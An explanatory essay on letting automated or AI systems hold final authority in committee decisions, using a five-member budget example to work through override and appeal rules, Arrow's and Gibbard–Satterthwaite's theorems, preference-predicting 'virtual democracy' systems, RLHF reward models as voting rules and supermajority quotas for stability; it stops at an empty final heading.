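# Giving automated systems the final decision in collective choices: stability and accountability

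## What it means to give a system the final decision

When boards, councils and committees make collective decisions, people who disagree must end up with one budget, appointment or ruling. Software has long helped them collect ballots and add up scores, and AI systems now also summarise submissions, draft proposals and recommend options. A group can go further and let a system's output stand as the decision unless someone reverses it. Whether to do so is a practical question, since Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has seated an AI system called SKAI on its board and Albania has given another, Diella, the title of minister.

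Final authority is the position in a decision procedure whose output takes effect unless a stated procedure reverses it. An automated decider is a software system, AI or not, that holds final authority over some class of decisions. The definition includes non-AI software because final authority has little to do with how clever or independent a system is. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for companies that use AI agents in their supply chains, warns against equating delegated decision authority with autonomy. A ten-line program that draws lots can have final authority over which child gets the last place at a school. A research agent that plans its own work for days has no final authority if it only produces a non-binding memo.

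### Five members and three budgets

Take a committee of five members that must adopt one of three budgets, A, B or C. Each member ranks all three.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 and 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. In this field, a preference profile is a list of every member's ranking. For example, a five-member committee must choose one of three budgets. Two members rank A first, two rank B first and one ranks C first, so no budget is the first choice of a majority. It is unclear which budget, if any, counts as the committee's choice, and whether the members would keep the one a system selected.

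### One decision, stage by stage

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, complained that economists tended to ignore the steps inside a decision. They listed four: initiation (somebody generates proposals), ratification (somebody chooses among them), implementation, and monitoring of the people involved. They argued that organisations whose managers do not bear the main financial consequences of their choices survive partly because the people who propose and carry out a project are not the ones who approve it and check its results.

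The budget committee's ratification can be divided into several steps. Someone first decides that budgets A, B and C are the only options, and a finance office that quietly drops a fourth budget has shaped the result before anybody votes. Members then rank the options, and staff supply facts such as revenue forecasts. A rule turns the rankings and facts into one output. The output takes effect when the treasury releases the money, and after that some person or body may have the power to reverse it.

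A system holds final authority if its output takes effect even when nobody responds to it. For example, a system that allocates a budget holds final authority if the money is then transferred automatically, but if someone must sign before the transfer, that person holds it.

The DAO, a 2016 investment fund that existed as code on the Ethereum blockchain, shows how widely one procedure can divide these stages among people and software. Outside contractors submitted projects, human "curators" cleared some of them for a vote, and holders of the fund's tokens decided by majority, according to Reed Smith's *SEC exercises jurisdiction over initial coin offerings* (2017). The DAO would then implement the projects that voters approved, as Carroll explains in *In the Matter of The DAO*. The software therefore acted last, and the curators could stop any project from reaching the voters, although they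 never chose a winner.

Even the most far-reaching delegation begins with a decision by people, which comes before all of these stages. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which the public or other affected people could have a say in how developers build an AI system. The first is whether anyone should build and deploy it for the purpose at all.

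A system that only applies a fixed rule written by people can still hold final authority over a collective choice. A program that counts ballots and releases money according to the result, for example, puts a miscount into effect just as surely as a correct count. There is some doubt about whether such a system decides anything, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says it does not in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under that guidance, a shop that settles in advance which payment cards it takes has made the decision itself, and the card terminal only applies it. A lettings platform that weighs a person's rental history and payment behaviour, and then blocks the lease, does make a decision. The ICO's usage suits a law about the treatment of individuals, but the wider usage is more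 helpful for collective choices.

### Override, revocation and appeal

An override replaces the system's decision in one case with a decision by a person or a group. If the system picks budget B and the committee adopts budget A instead, the committee has overridden the system. Revocation takes final authority away from the system for future cases. If the committee decides to choose next year's budget itself, it has revoked the delegation, but this year's B stands. An appeal is a review of a decision that an affected party can demand. A department that loses money under B can appeal if the rules entitle it to a review, and the reviewer may well confirm B.

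Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also have a stop button or something similar. Stopping a system does not revoke its mandate, and it resumes work when somebody switches it back on.

An appeal lets the person affected by a decision raise a problem with it, whereas an override depends on an overseer noticing that something has gone wrong. Section 80 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It requires organisations that take significant, solely automated decisions about people to let those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

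### Five roles

A system can take part in a group's decision as an adviser, a voting member, a tie-breaker, an aggregator or an arbitrator. These roles differ mainly in when, if ever, the system makes the final decision.

An adviser's recommendation is never the last step in a decision procedure, because somebody else must adopt it before it takes effect. Much of the research on AI in group decisions is about systems in this role. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes earlier work that treats AI as a partner in deliberation rather than a decision-maker, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) cites systems that guide a group's chat, manage its conversation or write notes on points of consensus.

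A system that votes as one member among several can sometimes be decisive without holding final authority. If the budget committee gave a system a sixth seat, its ballot would change the outcome only when the other five members had split closely enough, and the decision would still come from the count of all six. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* examines a related arrangement, in which the AI represents a human member instead of holding its own seat.

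A tie-breaker decides when the other votes don't settle the matter. Robert's Rules of Order, the best-known American manual of meeting procedure, gives the chair of a large assembly a similar role. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the chair votes only when the vote is by ballot or when the chair's vote will affect the result. An older edition, which USGenNet reproduces, also lets the chair create a tie, which defeats the motion, but doesn't let the chair vote again to break it. In the budget committee, A and B tie with two first choices each, so a system with the casting vote would choose between them. It would have the final decision only when there was a tie. Its power therefore depends on how often votes tie, which depends partly on who designs the ballot.

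An aggregator takes the members' rankings and applies an aggregation rule, which turns each preference profile into one group decision or ranking. Bachmann and colleagues propose modeling deployed AI systems in general as functions from people's preferences to an outcome, so that the established criteria for judging voting rules apply to them too. The aggregator has the final decision if its result takes effect without anyone certifying it. The system has hardly any discretion when members chose the rule and can recompute the result by hand. It has more when the rule is machine-learned, as in research Bachmann and colleagues also describe, where neural networks learn to map preference profiles to outcomes.

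An arbitrator is a third party whose decision binds the parties to a dispute. It may hear the members' rankings, but it decides on its own view of the merits. A system in this role could read the arguments for each budget and choose C, and C would take effect even though only member 5 ranks it first. The procedure is designed to end with the system's decision, and only the rules on override and appeal limit that decision.

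One system can hold several roles in the same decision. For example, a model might draft three budgets in March and break a tied vote on them in June. Rules that cover only the tie-breaking vote would miss the model's larger influence, which came from drafting the options.

### The official who always signs

Suppose the committee keeps the system as an adviser and gives the committee's treasurer the right to sign or refuse each of its proposals. Over several years the treasurer signs every one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their economic model shows why a superior may rationally approve proposals without examining them when the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things. In this example, the treasurer has formal authority and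 the system may have real authority.

A treasurer who signs every proposal a system makes may have given it the final decision, but the signatures alone cannot establish this. A treasurer who studies each proposal and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who reads none of them. Their records would differ only if the system proposed something that should be refused, which may happen rarely or never during the years on record. Even a diligent treasurer can lose control earlier in the process. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off.

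One section of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a test for each kind of authority. For most organisations, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For the intelligence services, the test is whether the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An official who signs refusals without reading them still has the opportunity to reject them, so the decisions would probably count as human under the intelligence-services test but automated under the general one.

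Under draft guidance from the ICO (2026), the general test requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system, and to review every decision before it reaches the person concerned. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026.

Final authority, as defined above, belongs to whoever holds the formal right to decide. The treasurer has it as long as nothing happens without the treasurer's signature. A committee also needs to look at real authority to know whether it has in fact given the decision away.

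### Degrees of finality

A system's final authority can be weak or strong, depending on what it takes to reverse its output. It is weak if a simple majority can override the system. Three of the five committee members could then replace the system's budget with another, so the system has done little more than set a default. A default still matters when a vote is tied. The older edition of Robert's Rules that USGenNet reproduces requires a majority to reverse a ruling by an assembly's chair, so a tied vote sustains the ruling. Under the same principle, if one committee member is absent and the other four split evenly, the system's budget stands.

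A supermajority requirement makes the system's output harder to overturn. The Texas City Attorneys Association's *Quick Reference Guide to Robert's Rules of Order* (2024) lists a majority as the threshold for reversing the chair and two thirds for suspending the rules. With five members, a two-thirds requirement means four votes, so any two members could keep the system's budget in place against the other three.

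A decision is even more final when only its procedure can be reviewed. The reviewer may ask whether the system received the correct rankings, applied the announced rule and stayed within its authority, but not whether B was a wiser choice than A. The most final decisions are irrevocable, meaning that no procedure exists for reversing them.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale to grade how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly on the rules for an AI model. At level 1, the process only informs the authority. At level 2, its output takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it through a predetermined procedure. At level 3, the output is binding unless it proves infeasible or falls outside the remit. Levels 4 and 5 concern who starts the process and who decides when and how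 to use it, rather than whether its output can be reversed. The same distinction applies to automated systems. A committee might let a system choose a budget only on request, or have it choose whenever the members miss their deadline. The output could be equally hard to reverse in both cases, but in the second the members have also given up control over when the system acts.

A system's decisions can be binding even when the delegation is temporary. Ovadya and colleagues note that a process can be binding for two years, or until some condition is met. A committee could likewise rule out overrides during the year but keep the right to revoke the whole arrangement by simple majority at the year's end.

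*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) measures delegation on another scale, as a weight α between 0 and 1. The organisation carries out α × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (a validated reference recommendation), so at α = 1 it follows the AI completely. This works for quantities such as how much stock to order, but a committee choosing between budgets A and B cannot adopt 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other without creating a third budget that nobody ranked. The weight also does not determine who may reverse the result, since an organisation can set α to 1 and still let any manager cancel the order.

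A claim that an automated decision is irrevocable should specify for whom, because a decision that is final within its procedure can still be reversed from outside it. On 17 June 2016, a hacker exploited a flaw in The DAO's code and took roughly a third of the money the fund had raised. The co-founders of Slock.it and others in the Ethereum ecosystem then changed part of the blockchain's underlying code, which moved the diverted money to a recovery address, according to LexBlog. Their ability to change that code gave them a power of reversal that the fund's own voting procedure did not provide.

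### Three senses of stability

Stability can mean that a decision stays in place once the system has made it. If the system announces B and enough members immediately join to replace it, the decision was unstable in this sense. The threshold for an override directly affects how likely this is.

Stability can also mean that members do not gain by manipulating the procedure. Member 5, whose true ranking is C, A, B, might get a better result by reporting a different ranking. The system may then apply its rule correctly to false information.

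Giving a system the final decision can also mean that the group does not abandon the delegation. Barberà and Jackson (2004) make this idea precise in *Choosing How to Choose*. They reduce a constitution to a voting rule for ordinary business and a possibly different rule for changing the constitution. A constitution is self-stable if the society would not vote to change it under its own rules, and they argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure. By analogy, the committee's delegation is self-stable if the members would vote to keep it under whatever rule governs revocation.

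A ban on overrides keeps every decision in place, even when members dislike it. But it gives member 5 no reason to report honestly, and it gives members more reason to vote for revocation, because they cannot undo a budget they dislike.

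## Combining members' preferences into one decision

In the budget example, the system has to combine five rankings into one decision. Members 1 and 2 rank the budgets A, B, C; members 3 and 4 rank them B, C, A; and member 5 ranks them C, A, B. An obvious procedure is to compare the budgets two at a time and follow the majority. A beats B by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 4 to 1, but C beats A by 3 to 2. Whichever budget the system chooses, a majority of the committee prefers a different one and may want to reverse the choice.

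This pattern is a majority cycle. Each member has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency appears only when the system adds the rankings together.

### Counting points instead of majorities

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, always ranks the options. With three options, each member gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. B gets 6 points, A gets 5 and C gets 4, so B wins.

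Now suppose the treasury rules out C before the vote. A then beats B by 3 to 2. Removing C has reversed the result, even though C was in last place and no member has changed their mind about A and B.

The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how each member ranks A against B. The condition also applies when members change their minds while all three budgets are still available. If members 3 and 4 decide that C is the worst budget and report B, A, C, then A has 7 points and B has 6, even though every member still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

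This matters a good deal if the system also drafts the options. If it adds a fourth budget, A′, that is almost identical to A, and every member ranks A′ just below A, the four-option count (3, 2, 1 and 0 points) gives A 10 points, B 8, C 7 and A′ 5. The winner changes from B to A, even though no member ranks A′ first.

Different voting rules can each elect a different option from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which in this case breaks the majority cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B. An instruction to "follow the members' preferences" would therefore not determine which of the three a system should choose.

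### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no formula removes the difficulty. His theorem concerns any rule that turns members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Conitzer and colleagues list the conditions such a rule must meet. It must work for every possible combination of rankings, and the group ranking must be complete and transitive (if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C). If every member ranks A above B, so must the group. The rule must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how members rank those two. Only dictatorships meet all these conditions, and in a dictatorship the group ranking follows one member's preferences however everyone else votes.

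The budget committee can illustrate the proof. A set of members is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other members report. The whole committee is decisive because the group must follow a unanimous preference. The proof shows that any decisive set of two or more members contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive set of one person.

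If some members can decide one pair of options against everyone else's wishes, they can decide every pair. Suppose these members can get budget A ranked above budget B when everyone else ranks B above A. Let them rank three budgets in the order A, B, C, and let everyone else put B first, with A and C in either order. The group ranks A above B by assumption and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must rank A above C. By independence, the position of B doesn't affect how the group ranks A against C. These members can therefore get A ranked above C whenever they all prefer it, however the others rank those two budgets. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

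Suppose that members 1 to 4 together are decisive and that the committee has its actual rankings. All four rank B above C, so the group does too. If the group also ranks A above C, members 1 and 2 have prevailed on that pair against everybody else, so they are decisive, because power over one pair extends to every pair. If the group does not rank A above C, it must rank B above A, because it ranks B above C. Members 3 and 4 have then prevailed on that pair against everybody else, so they are decisive. In either case, repeating the argument with rankings of the same cyclic kind, in which the two decisive members differ, leaves one dictator.

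The theorem applies whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a large language model combines the members' rankings, because it covers every way of turning them into a group ranking. A more intelligent system can search through more rules, but it will not find one that meets all the conditions without a dictator.

Arrow's conditions still apply when an intelligent system has information beyond the rankings, such as next year's revenue. In the model of Bachmann and colleagues, a system takes this information as an input X, together with each person's stated preferences. For any fixed X, the system is a function of the preferences alone, and Arrow's conditions apply to that function.

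Giving the system its own ranking, to be used only where the members disagree, can still produce a cycle. Suppose that only members 1 and 5 attend, and that the system's ranking is B, C, A. Both members rank A above B, so the group does too. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the system's ranking decides them, placing B above C and C above A. The result is another cycle.

Asking for one winner instead of a complete ranking doesn't solve the problem either. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers such rules. An intelligent system can help in another way, by finding a fourth budget that every member prefers to A, B and C. But this changes the options, and if no such budget exists, the committee still has to combine its members' rankings.

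### What it costs to relax a condition

Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson of the literature after Arrow is to weaken Arrow's independence condition. The Borda count does this, but its results depend on which other options are on the list.

Members can also give the system more information than rankings, such as a score from 0 to 10 for each budget, which the system then adds up. Members 1 and 2 give A 10, B 5 and C 0, while member 5 gives C 10, A 5 and B 0. Members 3 and 4 give B 10 and C 9. If they give A 0, B wins with 30 points to 28 for C and 25 for A. If they give A 8, A wins with 41. Every member's ranking is the same in both cases, so a system that receives only rankings could not distinguish them.

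Adding scores in this way assumes that ten points mean the same to every member. Nobody can check that directly, and members have a reason to exaggerate. Observing which options people choose is a poor substitute for asking them how much they value each one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that two populations can produce identical results in pairwise comparisons and still differ in total welfare, unless the probability that people choose an option rises linearly with how much more they value it than the alternative.

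Cycles can also be avoided if some combinations of rankings never occur. If A is the largest budget, B the middle one and C the smallest, each member might have a preferred size and like budgets less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of members, the median member's first choice then beats every other option. The committee's preferences are not single-peaked only because member 5 ranks B last. If member 5 reported C, B, A instead, B would beat both rivals and the cycle would disappear. But a system cannot make people's preferences single-peaked, and budgets that differ in what they fund as well as in size often cannot be ordered along a single dimension.

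Another option is a lottery such as random dictatorship, in which the system draws one member and adopts that person's first choice. This gives A and B a 40 per cent chance each and C 20 per cent. Members have no reason to lie, since a ballot counts only when the system draws it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who analysed the method, called such solutions "unattractive" (cited in Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*).

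Halpern and colleagues describe a more refined draw, the maximal lottery, which sets its probabilities so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in pairwise majority votes. If one option beats all others, the lottery always chooses it. For the budget committee, the probabilities are 60 per cent for A and 20 per cent each for B and C. The committee would have to accept a one-in-five chance of C, which four of its five members like less than B, and it would need a way to check that the draw was honest.

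A committee may also ask which options are acceptable instead of which is best. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies this question when members report both how much they like each option and whether they consent to it. In this setting, a rule can judge each option independently of the others. If the rule must also treat members alike, treat equally valued options alike and never penalise an option for gaining approval, it must be an approval threshold, such as "at least half the members consent".

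Thresholds, however, don't account for who objects. Suppose each member of the committee accepts their top two budgets and rejects the last. A and C then have three approvals each and B has four, so all three pass a threshold of one half. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a veto power that grows with the size of a minority. A group may block an option that none of its members accept if they all rank more than a certain share of the options above it. That share is 1 minus the group's fraction of the membership. Members 1 and 2 make up two fifths of the committee and rank two thirds of the budgets above C, which is more than three fifths, so they can block it. Members 3 and 4 can block A in the same way. Member 5 alone cannot block B, because one member would have to rank more than four fifths of the budgets above it. Only B survives, which is a fairly good argument for B, although with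 other preferences the procedure could leave several budgets.

### When a false ranking pays

So far the system has received honest rankings. Under the Borda count, member 1 can do better by reporting A, C, B instead of A, B, C. This takes a point from B and gives it to C, so all three budgets have 5 points. If the committee breaks ties alphabetically, A wins, and member 1 gets their first choice instead of their second.

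Member 2 has the same opportunity. If both take it, C gets 6 points, A gets 5 and B gets 4, so the two members help elect the budget they like least.

Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that this weakness is general. If a rule without randomness selects one winner from members' rankings, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or there is some set of rankings in which a member gets a better result by reporting a false ranking. As with Arrow's theorem, this holds whatever kind of system applies the rule.

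The theorem doesn't show that such opportunities are common or easy to spot. Member 1 needs a good idea of the other four ballots and of what member 2 will do, so keeping ballots secret until the vote closes makes manipulation riskier. Where preferences are single-peaked, the committee can adopt the median of the members' reported ideal budgets. Members who misreport their ideal can then only leave the median unchanged or move it further from their true ideal. Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based procedures for choosing numerical limits, such as the error rate a system must stay below to be deployed.

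### Decisions that come with reasons

A decider that explains its decisions must keep its reasons consistent as well as its ranking of the options. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, and the law requires both that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
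| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each judge reasons correctly, a majority of a court can accept each of the two conditions for liability while a majority rejects liability. An opinion that reported the majority view on all three questions would then contradict itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

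In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a limit on groups that must judge at least two propositions and also their conjunction ("both are true"). No voting procedure for such a group can simultaneously accept every consistent set of individual judgments, give all members equal weight, decide each proposition by the same formula from the members' judgments on that proposition alone, and always give complete and consistent answers.

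A court, or a system that stands in for one, has to give up one of these requirements. It can have the judges vote on each of the two conditions and derive the verdict from the results, which makes the defendant liable even though two of the three judges disagree. Or it can have them vote on the verdict directly, in which case the defendant is not liable and the system cannot cite the majority's view of the conditions as its reasons. The group should choose between these methods in advance, because a capable language model could write a fluent opinion for either result.

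In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) raise the related worry that nobody can be sure the reasons a single large model gives for a decision are the ones that determined it. They propose building a separate model of each stakeholder group's preferences and combining the models by a published rule, which would make the choice between values public. For example, a simple majority vote might put every polluting power plant in one neighbourhood, while a vote weighted by how badly each person would suffer might spread them out. Nobody has built such a system for regulation, and the proposed one would only make recommendations to a human regulator.

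### Predicting votes instead of counting them

Voting by ballot requires members to consider the options for every decision. Where decisions are frequent or urgent, some researchers propose having a system learn each member's preferences beforehand, predict how that member would rank the options in a new case, and combine the predictions. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) calls this approach virtual democracy and cites applications to self-driving cars, food donations and kidney exchange.

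The largest test used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. Each person's model is a list of weights β, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum β·x. The predicted chance that the person prefers x to z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since a car cannot run 1.3 million models in an emergency, the researchers averaged everyone's weights into one model.

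With that single model, it no longer matters much which voting rule the car applies. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that plurality, Borda and several other standard rules would all accept the outcome with the highest average value, and that under Borda, dropping losing outcomes from the list does not change the winner. These results don't contradict Arrow's theorem, because averaging puts everyone on one scale of value and so removes the disagreements that cause cycles before any voting rule applies. Averaging also assumes that one person's weights are comparable with another's.

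The researchers checked the averaged model on 3,000 test cases. It picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures show how often averaging keeps the same winner, but not how well the individual models matched real people, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million would have voted on the test cases. Each person had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, the method found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100.

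Averaging can also treat a minority badly. Feffer and colleagues model a population of two groups, each with a single set of preferences. Even when everyone reports honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' values diverge. By their formula, a minority of 25 per cent wins about 20 per cent of disputes when its preference vector is at right angles to the majority's, and about 9 per cent when the angle is 150 degrees. If the groups report strategically, there may be no stable outcome in which each settles on one report, but if there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

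The group can avoid the averaging step. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) learns one model per country from the Moral Machine data, has each country approve its predicted favourite, and applies voting rules to those approvals. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that systems like this one use survey data as a proxy for moral facts, a problem that remains under any voting rule. The objection is weaker for a budget, which is largely a matter of what the members want.

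### Stakeholders who built their own models

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied virtual democracy in a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that can use it. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of how they would allocate donations. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Staff receive the result as a recommendation with an explanation, and they make the final decision.

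In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, a few dozen stakeholders took part, many answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted pairwise choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

An accuracy of 90 per cent may be too low for a close vote in a small group. If a system predicted each member's preference correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, it would find the committee's 3–2 majority for A over B only about 78 per cent of the time. In a very large group, independent errors would mostly cancel out and leave the majority intact, but shared errors would not, for example if the system made the same mistake about everyone who rents a home.

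Accuracy on individual votes is an incomplete test of a system that predicts them. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict missing votes on online consultation platforms. The data came from four consultations with over 90,000 participants, a million votes and 22 languages. Models with similar accuracy on individual votes differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of support.

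Predictions can nevertheless improve estimates made from a small sample. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which builds on work by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, asked volunteers to choose between random pairs of policy proposals and fine-tuned language models on their answers. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of citizens gave better estimates of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. This is evidence for using predictions to estimate opinion, which a committee of five doesn't need to do because it can ask all its members.

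Asking is harder when a member is absent. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes using a person's past approvals to learn how much they care about, say, cost and feasibility, and then entering their predicted approvals in the votes they miss. If member 5 were away, an artificial delegate could restore the 3–2 majority for A over B. It would do so even if member 5 had since come to prefer B, and nobody at the meeting would know about the change.

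The inference step therefore adds a source of error that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover, and the theorem still applies. If the predicted rankings are the five in the table, they produce the same cycle that ballots would have.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses predictions of this kind in a group discussion. Participants write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that handles cycles by comparing chains of pairwise majorities. Participants then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

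In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe an experiment of this general kind in which people preferred the AI's group statements to human-written ones. This result supports using AI to draft statements more than using it to rank them. Even if the Habermas Machine perfectly predicted all five rankings of the three budgets, the Schulze method would leave A and B tied.

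### AI systems as voting rules

Many language models already contain a rule for combining people's preferences, though nobody chose it for that purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. When the people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences.

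According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual training objective ranks answers by their Borda scores in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. An answer's Borda score is how often a random person prefers it to a random alternative. If developers first replace each set of votes with the majority's choice, the objective instead follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats.

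Reward models are therefore sensitive to near-copies, as the Borda count is, and language models produce many paraphrases. The survey describes a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers must still decide when two answers count as similar.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count because they score answers by shared features, so one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second, which the Borda count never does. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in deployed models.

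Relying on comparisons also limits how much welfare any rule can guarantee. Let η measure how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. In the worst case, the best possible welfare exceeds the Borda winner's by a factor that grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η². With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a factor below about η/2, which the maximal lottery achieves. More comparisons per person would help, and under some assumptions two are enough to pursue any chosen definition of welfare.

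Bachmann and colleagues apply the criteria for voting rules to whole AI systems, but they would count how often a system breaks a condition instead of demanding perfect compliance. Under one of their conditions, participation, nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences. To test this, an evaluator runs the system with and without one person's input and records which result suits that person better. An evaluator can also compare the system's normal decision with the one it reaches when it ignores everybody's input. If all the members prefer the decision made without their input, the system has used that input badly.

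The proposal also includes looking at a series of decisions, since a group with 40 per cent of the members might reasonably expect to influence at least 40 per cent of the outcomes. It is conceptual and includes no measurements. A committee could run these tests on past budgets before giving a system the final decision, but the scores would depend heavily on which years and which alternative budgets it included.

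## Whether a final decision stays settled

If any three of the five budget committee members can override the system, a majority would replace any option it chooses, because the members' rankings form a majority cycle. Members 3, 4 and 5 would replace A with C, members 1 to 4 would replace C with B, and members 1, 2 and 5 would replace B with A.

The core is the set of options that no coalition able to replace them wants to replace. When an override needs three votes, this committee's core is empty. When it needs four, the only replacement with enough support is B for C, so the core contains A and B. When it needs all five, C is in the core too, because member 5 ranks it first and would not vote to replace it.

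The higher quota makes the decision harder to override but no better. With a quota of four, a choice between A and B made by coin toss would be as safe from an override as one made after a month of studying both budgets. Raising the quota also gives the system more discretion. With a quota of five, it could impose C even though four members prefer B.

### How high the quota must be

With n members and m options, the core is nonempty for any set of member rankings if the override quota q is greater than n(m − 1)/m. This bound comes from *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1974). Greenberg proved in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (1979) that no lower quota gives the same guarantee.

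Such a quota is enough because an empty core would lead to a contradiction. If the core is empty, then for every option there is another that at least q members prefer. A path that keeps moving from one option to another that at least q members prefer must eventually revisit an option, since there are only m of them, and this makes a cycle of at most m moves. At most n − q members disagree with each move, so at most m(n − q) members disagree with at least one move in the cycle. If q is greater than n(m − 1)/m, that number is less than n, so at least one member agrees with every move. This member would have to prefer each option in the cycle to the one before it, including the first to the last, which is impossible with a consistent ranking.

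With five members, four votes are enough for three budgets, where the bound is 3.33, and for four budgets, where it is 3.75. For five budgets the bound is exactly 4, so the committee needs unanimity. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, describes the rankings that produce a cycle in this case. One member ranks the budgets A, B, C, D, E, the next ranks them B, C, D, E, A, and each later member likewise moves the previous member's first choice to last place. Four of the five members then prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and the pattern continues until four prefer E to A. Every budget therefore loses to another by four votes to one.

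A quota that is safe today may therefore fail once members can propose more replacements. If anyone may draft a new budget after the system announces its choice, the committee cannot rely on a four-vote quota to settle the matter.

Many budgets also differ by degrees, so members could propose infinitely many. Greenberg's theorem covers this case if members' preferences are continuous and convex, which roughly means they don't dislike compromises between budgets they find acceptable. When the options fill a space of d dimensions, the quota must exceed d/(d + 1) of the members. Dividing a fixed sum among three departments involves two dimensions, because the third share follows from the other two, so the quota must exceed two thirds. With five departments it must exceed four fifths, which means a committee of five must be unanimous.

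Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, show that a committee mostly cannot avoid such high quotas by giving its members unequal powers. They looked at rules that never produce cycles, work for all rankings, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. When there are more options than members, any such rule must let at least one member veto some minimum number of the pairwise decisions. A full veto prevents cycles because its holder would have to approve every step of one. But if the committee gave that veto to the system, members could override a decision only when the system agreed with them.

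### The 64 per cent rule

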